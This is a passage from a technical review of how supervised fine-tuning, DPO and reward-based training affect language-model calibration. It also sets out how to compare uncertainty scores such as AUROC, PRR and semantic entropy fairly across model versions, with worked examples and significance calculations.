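The number of updates matters. *Confident in a Confidence Score* fine-tuned six models with between 100 and 2,000 examples and tested 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score. The number of examples significantly affected PRR in 31 combinations when the number of epochs was fixed, but in only 13 when training was fixed at 2,500 steps. PRR also fell by as much as 0.29 from one epoch to the next, so researchers should choose a stopping rule before they see any test results.

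### What to hold fixed

Every version of a model should get the same prompt and have its confidence measured in the same way. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), the correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards, but the first figure used confidence that the models stated in words, and the second used a linear probe of their internal activations. The paper points out that both the training and the method changed, and it treats the comparison as a preliminary step because an untrained probe gives arbitrary numbers. Training a probe on the original model, with that model's weights frozen, would separate the effect of training from the effect of the measurement method.

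Developers usually introduce the chat format along with post-training, so a fair comparison should control for the chat format separately. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) therefore tests each tuned model with and without its chat template.

The sampling temperature should be the same for every version too. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) reports that temperature affects a model's accuracy separately from how much its confidence reveals about its errors. Fixing the temperature still leaves some differences in place, because fine-tuning can sharpen or flatten a model's probabilities much as a change of temperature would. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, a study of image classifiers, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue for comparing models on log-likelihood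 only after fitting the best temperature for each. The same idea is useful for language models. A study can report results at a fixed temperature, to show what happens if someone swaps one model for another and changes nothing else, and at fitted temperatures, to show what difference remains after a simple correction.

The number of samples per question should be the same for every model version, because it limits how high semantic entropy can go. The rules for grouping and grading answers should also stay the same, although the same grading rule can still produce different errors on each version's answers.

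Finally, the test questions must be new to every version. This rules out rewordings of training questions as well as exact duplicates. For SQuAD, all the questions about one passage belong on the same side of the split. The questions used to fit a temperature or a threshold should come from neither the training set nor the test set.

### When the answers change too

Even with all of this held fixed, each version of the model gives its own answers. This changes both accuracy and the labels used to compute AUROC and calibration error.

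Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and each answer gets an uncertainty score of either low or high. The original model gets 60 questions right, all with low uncertainty. It gets 40 wrong, 30 with high uncertainty and 10 with low. The score's AUROC is 0.875, counting ties as half. The model could then be trained in one of two ways. One teaches it the answers to 20 of the questions it got wrong with high uncertainty, so that it now gets them right with low uncertainty. The other makes it forget 20 answers it originally got right, so that it now gives scattered wrong answers to those questions with high uncertainty. Nothing else changes in either case.

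| | Learns 20 answers | Forgets 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% → 80% | 60% → 40% |
| AUROC on the model's own answers | 0.875 → 0.75 | 0.875 → 0.917 |
| AUROC on the original model's answers | 0.875 → 0.625 | 0.875 → 0.708 |
| AUROC on questions whose label didn't change | 0.75 → 0.75 | 0.875 → 0.875 |

The models all make the same ten confident errors. The model that learned something has a worse AUROC on its own answers because it stopped making errors that were easy to detect, while the model that forgot something has a better AUROC because it added such errors.

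Ashukha and colleagues conclude from this kind of problem that AUROCs for detecting errors can't be directly compared between models, because each model's right and wrong answers define a different classification task. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) also warns of considerable bias when two methods lead to different errors. The objection is sound if the aim is to find out whether training improved the uncertainty score, but someone choosing between two finished systems can still use both AUROCs if they also look at accuracy.

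Calibration error can fall just because accuracy rises. If a model's confidence stays at 80% while its accuracy rises from 60% to 75%, its calibration error falls from 0.20 to 0.05.

**Scoring one fixed set of answers.** One remedy is to take the original model's answers, label them once as correct or incorrect, and test how well each version's uncertainty predicts those labels, so that every version faces the same task. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026) requires a common set of labels and excludes comparisons between error detectors attached to different models. This condition is easy to meet in multiple-choice tests because every model can score the same listed options, as in the experiments by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. Li and colleagues do something similar for free-form answers, using a fine-tuned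 model's semantic entropy to predict the original model's errors.

The table shows the drawback. The model that learned 20 answers drops to 0.625 because it is now certain about questions that the original model got wrong. Style can also distort a score that measures confidence in one particular answer, because a fine-tuned model may give a low probability to the original model's wording of a fact it knows. It helps to score each version's uncertainty on the fine-tuned model's answers too. An advantage that appears on both sets of answers is unlikely to come from the choice of answers.

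**Keeping only questions with the same label.** Another remedy is to drop every question that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. In the example, this correctly shows that the uncertainty score is no better or worse on the remaining 80 questions. But it leaves out the questions that training affected most, which are often borderline cases where a good uncertainty score would be especially useful. A model can also replace one wrong answer with another, which changes the answer but not the label. Some labels also flip by chance, and running the original model twice gives a baseline for the number of flips to expect without training.

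**Reporting accuracy next to every result** alerts readers to differences in accuracy, though it doesn't correct for them. Steyvers and colleagues' fine-tuning raised AUROC by 0.17 on new questions from the training datasets, while accuracy changed by only 0.01, with a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.03. They had trained the model on its own most common answers, so they expected no gain in accuracy and could argue that accuracy didn't explain the rise in AUROC. But equal accuracy can still hide changes in which answers are labeled correct. A model that learns 20 answers and forgets 20 others has the same accuracy as before, so the number of changes in each direction is worth reporting too.

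Researchers disagree about how much accuracy affects AUROC in practice. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) tested 484 image classifiers and found a correlation of only 0.03 between AUROC and accuracy, and the model with the best AUROC had the fourth-best accuracy. So inaccurate models don't get higher AUROC in general. But we can't infer much from this about a single model before and after training, where a change in accuracy could raise or lower AUROC.

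Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, prefer to correct for task performance. They use meta-d′, a measure from psychology of how well confidence separates right from wrong answers, expressed in the same units as task performance. The ratio of meta-d′ to task performance shows how much of the available information the confidence ratings use. The method suits tasks with two possible responses, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, but free-form question answering allows many. They also note recent evidence that the ratio isn't fully independent of performance.

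*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* offers an alternative for such cases, a ratio that divides the information confidence carries about correctness by the total uncertainty about correctness. A ratio of 1 means that every error can be identified from confidence. This doesn't solve the problem in the table, because the ratio moves in the same direction as AUROC. It is 0.57 for the original model, 0.37 for the one that learned and 0.63 for the one that forgot.

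An AUROC pooled over several datasets also compares wrong answers from one dataset with right answers from another, so it depends on the mix of answers in the pool. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 uncertainty scores on one language model's 11,019 saved answers to questions from four datasets. In 66 comparisons, one score did better than another within every dataset but worse on some mixture of the four. Training that improves accuracy on one dataset more than another changes the mix of right and wrong answers, so each dataset should have its own AUROC.

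### Thresholds don't carry over

Many systems flag an answer when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. Suppose an operator draws nine samples per question and flags any answer whose semantic entropy exceeds 0.6 bits. The test set has 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones. Among the right answers, 50 have unanimous samples (0 bits), 30 have an 8-1 split (0.50 bits) and 20 have a 7-1-1 split (0.99 bits). Among the wrong answers, the counts are 20, 20 and 60.

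Fine-tuning then moves one sample in every set from the largest group to a new answer of its own. Unanimous sets become 8-1, 8-1 sets become 7-1-1, and 7-1-1 sets become 6-1-1-1, which has an entropy of 1.45 bits.

| | Right answers that pass | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Before, threshold 0.6 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| After, threshold 0.6 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| After, threshold 1.2 | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |

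With the old threshold, the fine-tuned model seems to let through half as many errors, but the system also flags half of the right answers. Changing the threshold to pass 80 right answers brings back exactly the old error rate, because the ranking of the questions did not change. A fair comparison therefore sets a separate threshold for each version by the same rule, such as passing 80% of right answers. Alternatively, every version can refuse the same number of answers, which Ashukha and colleagues prefer.

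Researchers should set the threshold using questions outside the test set. If they set it on the test questions, 80% of the right answers pass by construction, so the test doesn't measure how many will pass in use. If they set the threshold from 120 right answers, the true pass rate on new questions could easily be from 73% to 87%.

When labelled questions are scarce, the procedure Ashukha and colleagues use to fit temperatures also works for thresholds. They randomly split the test set in half, fit on each half and measure on the other, then repeat this five times and average the results.

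### How large a difference has to be

A set of test questions is a sample from all the questions someone might have asked, so every result has sampling error. For AUROC, the usual standard error comes from Hanley and McNeil. In the form that *A comparison of per sample global scaling and per gene normalization methods*, a study of gene activity, gives for it, with $A$ for the AUROC, $n_w$ for the number of wrong answers and $n_r$ for the number of right ones, it is

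$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_w - 1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (n_r - 1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{n_w\, n_r}},$$

where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$.

If a model answers 30% of 400 questions correctly and has an AUROC of 0.75, then $n_w$ is 280, $n_r$ is 120, $Q_1$ is 0.600 and $Q_2$ is 0.643, which gives a standard error of about 0.025. The difference between two independent AUROCs of this kind has a standard error $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 0.035, so the measured difference must be about 0.07 to be significant at the usual 95% level. A true difference of 0.07 would reach significance only about half the time. The true difference has to be about 0.10 to be detected with 80% probability.

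These numbers are realistic. Li and colleagues report accuracies that are all multiples of 1/400 after rounding, which suggests they used 400 test questions per dataset. They report AUROCs without standard errors.

**Pairing the questions.** Different versions of a model tend to find the same questions easy, so their errors of measurement partly cancel when they answer the same test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a paired difference as

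$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2 - 2\rho\,\text{SE}_1\text{SE}_2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two results. Miller applies it to average scores, but the same relation holds for AUROCs. In the example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the difference needed for significance from 0.07 to 0.05, and a correlation of 0.8 lowers it to 0.03.

In practice it's easier to use a paired bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the test set:

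1. Draw 400 questions from the 400 at random, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each question drawn, take the uncertainty score and the label from both versions of the model.
3. Compute both AUROCs and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

*pROC*, a software package for comparing such curves, includes a similar bootstrap as one of several tests. It also uses 2,000 resamples by default, but it calculates a p-value from the standard deviation of the differences instead of taking the middle 95%. It also defaults to keeping the numbers of positive and negative cases fixed in each resample, which makes sense when both scores share one set of labels. When each version has its own labels, one version can answer a question correctly and the other incorrectly, so the bootstrap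 has to resample whole questions. The same procedure works for calibration error, but it doesn't remove the bias from small bins.

Questions about the same passage aren't independent, so for SQuAD the bootstrap should resample whole passages, keeping each passage's questions together. Miller found that ignoring this dependence can make results look far more precise than they are. On DROP, another reading test with many questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating questions as independent.

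The fixed-answer design has an advantage here because its labels are identical for every version. In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.82 when two medical tests are used on the same patients. With a correlation of 0.3 between the tests, the comparison needs 2,807 cases in each group, which here would mean 2,807 right and 2,807 wrong answers. With a correlation of 0.8, it needs 909 in each. Detecting a rise of 0.10 takes only 36 to 107.

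Accuracy also has sampling error, about 2.3 points for a model that answers 30% of 400 questions correctly. Marking several sampled answers per question reduces it. In Miller's example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, marking four answers per question instead of one halves the variance. Lowering the temperature to get repeatable answers doesn't help, because in the same example the variance stays at its one-answer level and more samples can't reduce it.

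A bootstrap over questions treats each trained model as fixed. It can show that two models differ, but not that the training method caused the difference, because the same method with a different random seed would also produce a somewhat different model. Adding test questions doesn't reduce this variation, so researchers have to repeat the training with different seeds.

Results can vary a lot between random seeds. *Confident in a Confidence Score* trained every model with three seeds. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, fine-tuning raised the PRR of average token probability by 0.081 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.072 between seeds. With only three runs, the 95% interval for the average change is about −0.10 to 0.26, so we can't tell whether the score got better or worse. Three seeds were enough for BART, because its PRR rose much more and the standard deviation was only 0.006.

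### Picking the best of several variants

Suppose researchers test three variants of a new method on 400 questions, and none is truly better than the control. Each measured AUROC is off by chance, so the highest of the three will on average be about 0.02 above the true value if the errors are independent, or about 0.015 if their correlation is 0.5. Reporting only the highest result would make this chance error look like an improvement.

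Li and colleagues compare fine-tuning with sampling at a higher temperature, and report the best of three fine-tuned variants for each model and dataset. The average gain over 18 comparisons is 0.056, so picking the best variant probably explains part of it but not all. DPO was best seven times, the combination of SFT and DPO six times, and SFT alone six times or fewer, which gives little guidance on which variant to use next.

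Researchers can keep the comparison fair by choosing the variant on separate questions and running only that one on the test set, or by reporting every variant. The same applies to choosing a temperature, an uncertainty score or an epoch. Movahhedrad and colleagues fixed their labels, the direction of each score and the split of the data before computing any comparisons.

If training had no effect, about 11 of 216 comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. *Confident in a Confidence Score* uses Holm's correction, which tests the smallest p-value against 0.05/216, the next against 0.05/215, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold.

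### What to report

A report that compares training regimes should state:

- the starting checkpoint, any post-training it already had, and the number of questions, examples and updates for each regime;
- the prompt, chat format, temperature, number of samples, grouping rule and marking rule;
- how the researchers separated the training, tuning and test questions;
- accuracy, average confidence, calibration error and AUROC for every regime and dataset, with the number of labels that flipped in each direction;
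- AUROC on a fixed set of answers, and whose answers they were;
- the rule for setting thresholds and the questions used to set them;
- the number of test questions and training seeds, with a paired interval for each difference;
- every variant tested, and how the researchers chose the one they recommend.

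## What standard fine-tuning does to calibration

Base models are usually well calibrated on short factual questions, while many chat models, which have gone through several further kinds of training, are overconfident. Nothing in preference training or reinforcement learning keeps confidence in line with accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pretraining, so it could in principle preserve calibration. It sometimes does, but it can also make a model overconfident or correct overconfidence left by earlier training.

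### Why next-token training can produce calibrated answers

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* offers an explanation for why base models are well calibrated. The researchers sample several answers to a question and measure confidence as the share that falls in the largest group of agreeing answers. The pretraining loss depends only on individual tokens, so there is no obvious reason for this share to match accuracy.

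Their explanation is that there is an easy way to lower a miscalibrated model's loss. Suppose a model gives its leading answer a probability of 0.7 on a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. If we multiply the probability of every string that expresses the leading answer by 0.64, then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1, the leading answer's probability drops to 0.6. Different wordings of it, such as "Tungsten" and "It is tungsten", keep their relative probabilities. The loss from how the model divides probability between the leading answer and everything else falls from 0.696 to 0.673 nats per question.

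The researchers prove that, for a given way of grouping answers, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. They also prove that if the average gap between confidence and accuracy is $e$, suitable adjustments can lower the loss by at least $2e^2$ nats per question. The guaranteed reduction is 0.02 nats for a gap of 0.1 but only 0.0008 for a gap of 0.02, so a small calibration error may raise a model's loss very little.

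The rest of the explanation is less certain. It assumes that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn, which related theory supports but does not prove for real language models. The adjustment also has to be easy to learn, and the difficulty is that a model chooses one token at a time. To multiply the probability of the leading answer by a factor $c$, the model has to change the probability of each next token $v$ as follows:

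$$p_{\text{new}}(v) \propto p(v)\,\bigl[1 + (c - 1)\,g(v)\bigr],$$

where $g(v)$ is the chance that the model will end up giving the leading answer if it writes $v$ next. Here is the calculation for a model that gives tungsten a total probability of 0.7, with $c = 0.64$:

| First token | Probability | Chance of ending with tungsten | Multiplier | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tungsten" | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
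| "It" | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| "Rhenium" | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0.13 |

Once the model makes the matching change after "It", tungsten's total probability is 0.6. But the model can make the right change to "It" only if, before writing anything, it has information about how often a sentence that begins with "It" will name tungsten.

To be calibrated, the model must be able to predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, but it doesn't need to identify the right one. This is plausible for a question about a capital city, but much less so for a long mathematics problem, where the model may have no way to predict its final answer before working through the steps.

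### Tests on base and post-trained models

The researchers tested these predictions in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The factual questions came from TriviaQA and SimpleQA, and the mathematics problems came from GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2. Each model saw five example questions with answers, then answered each test question 50 times at a temperature of 1. For factual questions, another language model grouped the answers by meaning. The researchers measured calibration with SmoothECE.

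Nearly all the base models, including models with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a short phrase or a full sentence. Calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues found that calibration improved with model size, but they measured it on the letters of multiple-choice options.

Base models were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, as the theory predicts. The base version of Qwen3-8B had calibration errors of about 0.02 and 0.03 on OpenMathInstruct-2 when it answered directly, and 0.20 when it reasoned first. The base models were underconfident when they reasoned first. On GSM8K, for instance, a model's most common final answer was almost always right, but many of its 50 attempts ended in other answers.

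The condition can be tested without reference answers. The researchers trained a small LoRA add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to give final answers to GSM8K problems immediately, in the same proportions as the original model. They repeated this for three answer styles (phrase, sentence and reasoning). Where the add-on reproduced the proportions well, the original model tended to be well calibrated. The poor fits all came from the reasoning style, except for one from the smallest model answering in sentences. This is good evidence that the condition and good calibration go together, though 15 cases from one model family and one dataset can't show that one causes the other.

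Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. But some of the largest calibration errors look more like problems with the format or extraction of the answers than ordinary overconfidence. On OpenMathInstruct-2, the post-trained Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters had errors of about 0.95 in one answer style. To have an error that large, a model must be nearly certain of its answers while getting only about 5% of them right, or fewer.

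Comparing the base model Mistral-7B with two versions of it helps to separate the stages of post-training. One version had supervised fine-tuning on example responses to instructions, and the other had both that and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two models were better calibrated. This fits the theory, which covers models trained with the pretraining loss and gives no reason to expect calibration after DPO. But all three models share one base model, and the fine-tuning data consisted of general instructions. Fine-tuning for several epochs on short reference answers could have a different effect.

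### Post-training and the chat format

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured how much of the miscalibration comes from post-training and how much from the chat format, which marks the user's and the assistant's turns. The questions came from MMLU, and the confidence score was the probability of the answer's letter. These are the calibration errors (ECE):

| Model | Base model | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
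|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Post-training raised ECE by 0.131 on average and the chat format added 0.027, so post-training accounts for more than four fifths of the total increase. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points after post-training and another 1.1 with the chat format, so a loss of accuracy can't explain the higher ECE. In each family, ECE rose 2 to 2.5 times as much in the smaller model as in the larger one.

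These figures probably measure confidence in the chosen answer only, which is the more familiar method, although the paper describes scoring the probabilities of all four options. Gemma 3 4B picks the right option 58% of the time in the chat format and has a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, an average over four options couldn't exceed about 0.36. If only the chosen option counted, a model that was always completely certain would score 0.42, close to the reported figure.

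The comparison also can't isolate the effect of supervised fine-tuning, because the post-trained models are the developers' finished versions, which typically combine supervised fine-tuning with preference training, reinforcement learning or both.

Asking the models about their confidence gave similar results. For P(True), the average ECE was 0.10 in the base models, 0.27 after post-training and 0.29 with the chat format, though the chat format lowered the error in three of the six models. Stated percentages were worse at every stage, with an average ECE of 0.39 even in the base models and 0.61 in the finished models with the chat format.

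### Higher confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then tested whether a model's confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as though the model had written it, or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. On MMLU, putting the answer in the assistant's turn raised confidence by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for verbal ratings from "very low" to "very high". ECE rose by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively.

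The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would not have chosen. For stated percentages, the wording also differed slightly, because the researchers asked about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. But the effect also appeared on a version of MMLU without listed options, where confidence was 8 to 20 points higher on average, and on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. It also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points for the three kinds of score on MMLU.

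Copying the model's answer into a user's message before asking about it reduces overconfidence without further training, but doesn't eliminate it. The model's confidences in four rival options should add up to 100%. Depending on the kind of score, the average total was between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared in the user's message.

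A comparison between training regimes should therefore keep the answer in the same position for every version of the model. Measuring agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem because the model doesn't have to judge an answer.

### An even split that comes from reversed signs

*Confident in a Confidence Score* reports that supervised fine-tuning had mixed effects on PRR, which measures how well confidence ranks a model's outputs. PRR got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, task and confidence score, and better in 104.

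Much of that even split comes from the signs of the scores. An appendix attributes the mirrored results for token entropy and token probability to these signs, so the researchers evidently did not reverse entropy before computing PRR. Average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, while entropy appeared to get worse in the same 13. Counting both gives 18 improvements and 18 losses, whatever effect fine-tuning had. With entropy reversed, the count is 26 improvements and 10 losses.

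Several other scores have the same problem. For the two Gemma models and the Qwen model, we can orient nine of the twelve scores so that a higher value always means more confidence. The other three multiply two kinds of measure, so their direction is less clear. With the nine oriented this way, PRR improved in 59 of 81 cases, including all 27 on SQuAD, the only question-answering task of the three.

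These gains don't show that fine-tuning gave the models better information about their errors. Some of the starting models were base models, and the researchers note that outputs before fine-tuning may not be attempts at the task, so confidence in them may mean little. A fairer baseline is the model after one epoch, when it has learned what kind of output to give. Between then and the end of training, the PRR of token probability on SQuAD changed by less than 0.01 in the two largest models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

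The study also has some evidence of growing overconfidence, which PRR can't measure. Between the first epoch and the end of training, Llama 3.1 8B's token probability rose while the quality of its answer fell on 51% of SQuAD questions. The opposite happened on 12%. Five of the six models showed the same imbalance on SQuAD. Token probability also had a small positive correlation with an output's similarity to the training data, so familiarity with the format or topic may raise confidence whether or not the answer is right.

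The paper reports that consistency-based scores tend towards underconfidence instead, but this finding may also be an effect of the signs. The paper's main example of such a score is the variance among repeated outputs, which falls as the outputs become more consistent. If the researchers treated variance as confidence, a model that became both more consistent and more accurate would have counted as underconfident.

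### Training on facts the model already knows

Fine-tuning datasets overlap with what a model learned in pretraining, and this overlap may cause overconfidence. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, tested this on Llama3-8B. They took training questions from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science dataset, asked the model each one several times, and sorted them into known and unknown according to whether its answers were right. They then fine-tuned the model on six mixtures of equal size, ranging from all unknown to all known.

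The model's calibration worsened as the mixture contained more known questions, both on OpenBookQA and on two datasets it had not trained on. Even a mixture with one known question for every four unknown ones gave worse calibration than unknown questions alone. Accuracy had no such regular pattern.

The course of training suggests why. When the model was trained on known questions, its accuracy on the test set stopped improving after about 200 steps, but its confidence kept rising. When it was trained on unknown questions, the two rose together. By step 600, the model trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% on both its right and its wrong answers. It was also worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the model trained on unknown questions.

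Fine-tuning can lower the loss by making a model more confident without making it more accurate. If a model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.9, raising that to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.095 nats but doesn't make the model more accurate on that question. If the changes that make the model more certain of this answer also affect other questions, its confidence will rise on those it gets wrong.

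Simply removing known questions isn't a reliable solution. Deleting a quarter of them improved calibration on ARC-Challenge, another set of science questions, but made it worse on OpenBookQA. Wang and colleagues instead developed CogCalib, which keeps all the questions but treats the known ones differently:

1. Fine-tune briefly in the ordinary way, so that the model learns the format of the answers.
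2. Choose a loss threshold that best separates known from unknown questions on a small labelled set, and update it regularly as the model learns.
3. Count a training question as known if its loss is below the threshold. A threshold of 0.5 nats, for example, corresponds to a probability of 0.61 for the reference answer.
4. Train on unknown questions with the ordinary loss. For known questions, add a term that discourages extreme confidence.

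One choice for the extra term is label smoothing, which lowers the target probability from 1 to a value such as 0.9. The term then increases as the model's probability rises above the target.

CogCalib reduced Llama3-8B's ECE by an average of 57% across seven datasets compared with standard fine-tuning, without loss of accuracy. On the multiple-choice datasets, it reduced ECE by 65% compared with standard fine-tuning and by 56% compared with standard fine-tuning followed by temperature scaling, which implies that temperature scaling alone removed only about a fifth of the error. The threshold identified known questions with about 99% accuracy on multiple-choice data but only 84% on questions with open-ended answers, where wording also affects the loss, so the method is less well suited to free-form question answering. A smoothing target of 0.9 is also unrelated to the model's actual accuracy,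 so the strength of the extra term still needs tuning.

### Preference collapse

Preference training can make a model much more one-sided than the people whose preferences it learns from. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse and argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that it is the reason for overconfidence after RLHF and DPO.

The DPO loss shows how it can happen. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

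$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the frozen starting model, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move. Suppose 70% of people prefer response A to response B. The average loss is then lowest when the logarithm of A's probability relative to B's has risen by $\ln(0.7/0.3)/\beta$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, that is a rise of about 8.5, which makes A roughly 4,800 times as likely relative to B as it was before. A model that started out giving them equal probabilities would now choose A over B 99.98% of the time, even though 30% of people prefer B. If each pair appears with only one person's judgment, the loss has no minimum at all, because widening the gap always lowers it.

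This calculation concerns preferences between whole responses, but Xiao and colleagues propose that the same tendency carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is correct. The overconfidence they found in preference-trained models fits this explanation, but other effects of post-training could also produce it.

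The proposed remedy is more supervised fine-tuning, on multiple-choice questions from the relevant field. This greatly reduced confidence in wrong answers and slightly increased confidence in right ones. A second version adds a direct correction for calibration. After each round, it sorts the training answers into bins by confidence and calculates the accuracy in each bin. It then trains the model's confidence towards that accuracy, so an answer with 90% confidence in a bin with 70% accuracy gets a target of 70%. Across several models and kinds of preference training, the methods reduced ECE from 14–20 percentage points to 2–7.

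Xiao and colleagues also argue that beyond some level of accuracy, a model can't improve further without losing calibration. This trade-off is better understood as a limit on what their kind of fine-tuning achieves. It can't be a general rule for confidence in the chosen answer, because a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of 0, however accurate it is.

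### Rewards that ignore confidence

A reward that depends on correctness but not confidence pushes a model towards always giving its most likely answer. Many training methods limit this effect with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best probability for each answer is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's average reward, and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

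Consider a group of questions where a model gives three candidate answers probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and each is right exactly that often. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the leading answer that maximizes the training objective is 0.80, which is 10 points too high. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is 0.998, almost 30 points too high. The amount of overconfidence therefore depends on $\beta$ as well as on the reward.

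This cause has less direct evidence than the others. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* attributes overconfidence in post-trained models to reward maximization, but those models went through several kinds of training. Yu and colleagues isolated a correctness reward and found only a small increase in average ECE. Using a second model to supply the reward may add another problem, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reward models favored confident responses whether or not they were right.

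Training can remove the incentive to exaggerate confidence if the reward also scores the confidence a model states. Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability $p$ of being right and states confidence $q$ in it. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between $q$ and that outcome. This squared difference is the penalty in the Brier score, so the expected reward is highest when $q = p$. The expected reward is then $p^2$, so the model still gets a higher expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. However, this reward doesn't stop the model's sampled answers from becoming nearly identical, so confidence estimated from their agreement could still be badly miscalibrated.

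### When supervised fine-tuning preserves calibration

The theory is compatible with the worse results for supervised fine-tuning because it applies only under certain conditions, one of which is that training stops before the loss on new questions starts to rise. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses this condition to explain why language models are better calibrated than many image classifiers. Language model developers watch the loss on held-out data, whereas image classifier developers often keep training as long as accuracy improves.

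Fine-tuning on a small question-answering dataset can easily resemble the training of those image classifiers. *Confident in a Confidence Score*, for example, allowed up to 200 epochs and stopped when a validation score no longer improved. If that score measures accuracy or word overlap, it won't reflect growing overconfidence. Suppose a model is right on 70% of new questions and its confidence in every answer rises from 0.70 to 0.95. Its accuracy stays the same, but its average log loss for predicting whether each answer is right rises from 0.61 to 0.93 nats. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would prevent much of this overconfidence, though it might reduce accuracy.

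The theory also requires the training questions to resemble the test questions, which suggests another explanation for Wang and colleagues' results. If a model trains only on questions it can already answer, its leading answer is right on almost all of them, so confidence close to 1 is well calibrated for those questions. The same confidence is too high on an ordinary test, where the model might be right only 70% of the time. If it trains only on questions it gets wrong, lowering its confidence reduces the loss. Calibration would then vary with the mixture of known and unknown questions even if the model memorized nothing. Measuring the loss on new questions with the same mixture would help separate the two explanations, because memorization would raise that loss and a difference between training and test questions would not.

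The effect of fine-tuning on calibration also depends on the starting model. A model that is overconfident after DPO has much more room to improve than a well-calibrated base model. This is probably why Xiao and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning improved calibration, while Wang and colleagues found that it often caused overconfidence.

Hu and colleagues found no calibration measurements in recent reports from leading developers, so such reports are unlikely to show how far these findings apply to the developers' largest models. The experiment with GPT-5.2 tested only the finished model, so it can't show which stage of training caused the model's overconfidence. Most of the evidence on separate stages comes from open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. The larger Llama, Qwen and Gemma models lost less calibration than the smaller ones, so results from small models may overstate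 the effect on the largest models.

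## Fine-tuning on varied wordings of the same answer

Standard SFT trains a model on one reference answer per question. Li and colleagues instead trained on up to nine wordings of each reference answer. They hoped that a model trained to vary its answers would stop repeating the same mistake, so that semantic entropy would detect more of its errors.

### Errors that repeat

The idea came from their pilot study, in which about 12% of one model's wrong SQuAD answers were identical in all ten samples. Any entropy threshold low enough to flag these errors would flag every other answer too.

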